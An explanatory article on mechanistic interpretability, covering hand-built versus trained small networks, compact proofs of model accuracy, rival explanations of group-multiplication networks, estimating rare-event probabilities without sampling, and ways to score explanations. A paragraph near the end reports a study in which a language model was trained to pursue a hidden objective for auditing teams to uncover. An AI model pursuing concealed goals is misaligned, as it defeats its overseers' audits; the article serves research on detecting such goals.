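The simplest case has two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second largest is just the smaller. A trained network with two hidden units and ten parameters gets this wrong about once in 13,000 inputs. After studying its weights, ARC's researchers wrote down a version that is always right. Once their network has read the first number, its two units hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀), and subtracting the second from the first gives back x₀. After the second number, they hold

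ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

The score for the first position is the first of these minus the second, and the score for the second position is the negative of that. If the numbers are 3 and then 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so the network picks the first position, where the 3 is.

| Numbers to read | Parameters of the trained network | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, built by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
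| 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% |

In every row, people have built a better network by hand than training produced. Yet ARC believes that it more or less understands the 32-parameter network but not the 432-parameter one. The hand-built network for ten numbers has 22 hidden units and the trained one has 16, most of which have no known counterpart in the hand-built network. ARC worked out what five of the trained units do. One, for example, keeps track of the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Most of the other eleven have too many strong connections for this kind of analysis.

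Building a network by hand therefore shows that people know one way to do a task. It is evidence about a trained network only if the hand-built network's parts match the trained network's. The addition network has more than 500 times as many parameters as the 432-parameter network, yet researchers understand it much better, so a small network is not necessarily easy to explain.

### Proving accuracy from the mechanism

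ARC also funded a project that set a stricter standard. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an explanation of a network to prove how accurate the network is. The network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to name the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all. Doing so proves the network's exact accuracy but requires no knowledge of the mechanism, so it explains nothing. A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once, so it needs a reason why the network answers them all correctly, and the mechanism can provide one.

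The network is a transformer with one attention head and no ReLU units. The head gives each number in the input a weight, then passes on a weighted average. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks, which were right 99.92% of the time on average, and found the same mechanism in all of them. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by 1, and copies the numbers with the most weight to the output. For the input 10, 49, 50 and 3, for example, 50 gets about 77% of the weight, 49 gets about 23%, and the other two get almost none.

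Each proof consists of a program that calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights, and a mathematical argument that this bound holds whatever the weights are. A proof based on a wrong explanation of the network therefore still gives a valid bound, though the bound may be too low to be useful. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic steps the program takes.

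The first big reduction in the number of inputs to check comes from the weighted average. For example, the network must be right on the input 10, 30, 50, 20 if it is right when the first two numbers are both 10, when they are both 30, and in a few similar cases. So it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), and there are at most 64³ = 262,144 ways to choose those. To get even shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues stopped checking these combinations and instead assumed the worst case for different parts of the network separately.

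| Proof | Arithmetic steps | Accuracy guaranteed | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Assume the worst about parts separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, with a cruder treatment of attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The last column counts the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour, given the structure the proof relies on. Trying every input relies on no structure, so it leaves 64 scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers.

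Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof. The shorter ones generally explained more but guaranteed less accuracy. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was better for networks whose attention more closely fitted the simple description. A short proof with a good guarantee is therefore evidence that an explanation is both simple and accurate. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation on both counts, however researchers arrived at it.

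### Why small errors add up

How much a proof can guarantee depends on how the prover chooses the worst case. Suppose two parts of a network contribute to the right answer's lead over the others. On some inputs the first contributes 0 and the second 10, and on the rest the first contributes 10 and the second 0, so the lead is always 10. A prover who takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0 + 0 = 0 and can prove nothing. The prover can avoid this by moving the predictable share of the second part's contribution into the first before taking the worst cases. In Gross and colleagues' proofs, this raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

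It does not help with errors that have no known pattern. Suppose the right answer leads by 5, and the weights that the explanation leaves out add 10,000 errors of 0.01 each. If their signs are unrelated, the errors mostly cancel, leaving a total of about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1, which is too small to change the answer. But unless a prover can justify assuming that they cancel, he or she has to allow for a total of 100.

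When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the weight tables behind the attention head, they had to allow for an error orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. Their network had only one layer, so the problem could be much worse in a language model.

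A proof of accuracy also requires an exact definition of the right answer. Such a definition is easy to give for the largest of four numbers, but nobody has one for a good summary. The proofs confirmed an explanation that the team already had, but led to no qualitatively new insights.

### Three explanations of the same kind of network

Compact proofs have since helped with a dispute that interventions had not settled. There are 5! = 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one and then another always has the same effect as a single rearrangement. A network with one hidden layer can learn to identify that single rearrangement from the two that produce it. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine in this way a group, and addition modulo 113 is another example.

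Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that such networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix, or table of numbers, multiply the two matrices, and compare the product with every candidate answer. The comparison is much like carrying out both rearrangements, undoing the candidate, and counting the objects that are back where they started. All five are back if the candidate is right, but at most three are if it is wrong, because at least two objects must be out of place.

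Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task and described a different algorithm. In their account, each neuron tests a yes-or-no condition, such as whether the combined rearrangement moves object 2 to place 4. The neuron stays close to zero if it does, and otherwise raises the scores of all the candidates that do not make that move. With enough such neurons, only one candidate has the highest score. Stander and colleagues wrote that they had completely reverse engineered the networks, and both teams supported their accounts with interventions.

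Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the task, and all 100 showed the patterns that both teams had described. Both teams were right about individual neurons, but neither explained precisely how the neurons work together. Wu and colleagues argue that the neurons form sets. The smallest common type of set uses five directions in a four-dimensional space, which change places just as the five objects do, and has a neuron for each of the 5 × 5 = 25 ordered pairs of directions.

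If a set is complete, the score it gives to a candidate z for the inputs x and y depends only on the combination

x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹

where ⋆ means combining two rearrangements and x⁻¹ undoes x. This combination leaves every object in place exactly when z is the right answer. An ideal network of this kind must therefore have the same lead on all 120² = 14,400 pairs of inputs, and one run is enough to check it. The rest of the proof limits how far the trained network's scores can be from the ideal ones.

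This proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every pair. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. For most of the others it guaranteed nothing, and when Wu and colleagues examined those networks, many did not fit their explanation. In some, for example, certain pairs of directions had no neuron. Among the 55 networks without such a mismatch, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7%.

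A proof based on Stander and colleagues' account could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. Chughtai and colleagues' account did not lead to a useful guarantee because it does not explain how the ReLU units multiply the tables. Their results also left unexplained why networks learn one kind of four-dimensional table much more often than another of the same size. The new explanation suggests the reason is that a complete set needs at least 25 neurons for the first kind and at least 100 for the second.

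A guarantee of zero does not refute an explanation, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been too pessimistic when they turned Stander and colleagues' account into a proof. They see interventions and proofs as complementary, since an intervention can provide strong evidence against an explanation and a tight, short proof can provide strong evidence for one. The failed proofs also showed Wu and colleagues that their own explanation did not cover about half of the networks.

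### Estimating instead of proving

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates that are good in typical cases. ARC has made this its main goal. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) aims to estimate a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as sampling can with the same amount of computation. Sampling means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results.

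An average can be very informative. If the output is 1 when an AI system does something catastrophic and 0 otherwise, the average is the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding a single case by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability with about a million runs and multiply the results.

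ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the network's structure. The term has no formal definition, but ARC researchers' rule of thumb is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network has a million possible inputs, its known structure suggests an average output of 0, and it outputs 1 on all of the first hundred inputs somebody tries. A sampler would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would count those hundred ones and keep 0 as the average for the remaining inputs, giving 100/1,000,000 = 0.0001. It would stay low until somebody found out why the network outputs 1 on those inputs.

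We can calculate a single unit's average output without running it. Suppose a ReLU unit multiplies two independent inputs by 3 and 4 and adds the results, and each input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sum then follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The unit outputs zero whenever the sum is negative, so its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Averaging the unit's output over 100 random inputs would typically give an answer that is off by about 0.3.

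After the first layer, the values no longer follow a bell curve exactly. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) account for this by tracking quantities called cumulants from layer to layer. The first- and second-order cumulants are the averages and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure departures from a bell curve. For random networks of width n and fixed depth, sampling needs about n²/ε² steps to get an error of about ε, while their best method needs about n/ε² when ε is small enough. They proved this for networks with polynomial activation functions and tested the method on ReLU networks.

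In networks with layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. The advantage was especially large for rare events. Using as much arithmetic as about 5,700 sample runs, the method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with an error of less than 30%. That many sample runs would find no case about 99 times out of 100.

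These networks were untrained, with random weights. In a trained network, high-order departures from a bell curve can matter a great deal, and the method might miss them. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests giving the estimator advice about which departures to track and updating that advice at every training step. Cryptography gives one reason to watch training. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be disguised so well that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If somebody disguised a network this way, a record of its training might help us understand it even though its final weights would not.

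In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer where only the output weights are trained. But an ARC researcher has since written that they "don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on its 432-parameter network. It has also launched a contest to improve its estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

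Success might not amount to understanding in the usual sense. ARC expects that a full explanation of a network could be as large and unreadable as the network itself, and that only an algorithm would use it. Developers might learn from such an algorithm how often a model would cause a catastrophe, though no person could follow the reason. Lillicrap and Kording, who want a compact description, would presumably say that people still did not understand the model.

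### Tests with a known answer

Researchers who explain an ordinary trained network have no right answer to check their explanation against. Stephen Casper tried to supply one by training two networks, an image network and a transformer, on data he had labelled with secret rules, and challenging others to recover the rules. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* reports that Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found the rule for the image network. For the transformer, they worked out how the network assigned its labels but not the rule Casper had used. They argued that nobody could feasibly recover that rule from the network, because the network had not learned it.

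A rule used to label the data is therefore an unreliable answer key, because training may find some other function that fits the labels, as in the three-point example. Writing an algorithm directly into the weights, as in ARC's hand-built networks, is more reliable. A method that cannot recover the algorithm from those weights is unlikely to work on anything harder. Success on them would be weaker evidence, because hand-written weights are tidier than trained ones.

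Other researchers plant an objective instead of an algorithm. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model. Teams with access to the model's weights and training data identified the objective. This test is closer to what developers need from an audit, but it is less informative about mechanism, because a team could succeed by finding revealing documents in the training data without learning how the model computes anything. In an ordinary audit, nobody knows whether there is a hidden objective, so a team that finds nothing cannot tell whether it has missed one.

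### Scoring an explanation

Because each test can miss something, Barez and colleagues recommend scoring every explanation in five ways.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores for different parts match the effects of changing them? | Correlation between the scores and the measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Share of lost performance that the parts restore |
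| Stability | Do the findings stay the same with new random seeds, settings or wording? | Agreement between features found with different seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Necessity and sufficiency scores |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand the explanation and use it? | Explanation utility |

A high score can hide a large drop in performance. Suppose a language model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 10 when researchers delete a layer's activity and falls back to 2.8 when they substitute features from a sparse autoencoder. The features have then removed (10 − 2.8)/(10 − 2) = 90% of the increase in loss. But if loss is proportional to model size to the power −0.1, we would expect a loss of 2.8 from a model about 29 times smaller.

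Barez and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no theoretical basis for deciding which scores are good enough, and that measuring all five dimensions takes a lot of resources. Studies with people are slow, and an explanation that is clear to interpretability researchers may mean nothing to a doctor who has to use the model. They still want researchers to report all five scores and any failures, and to compare each method with simple alternatives such as random directions in a layer's activity.

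They are particularly concerned about explanations that are persuasive but not faithful to the model. Researchers often choose the examples that illustrate a method best, and they show that its results make sense to people more often than they show that the results match what the model does. People who read a clear explanation of a model may feel that they understand it, so the proposed test of human understanding has them predict the model's outputs, with and without the explanation, and counts how many they get right.
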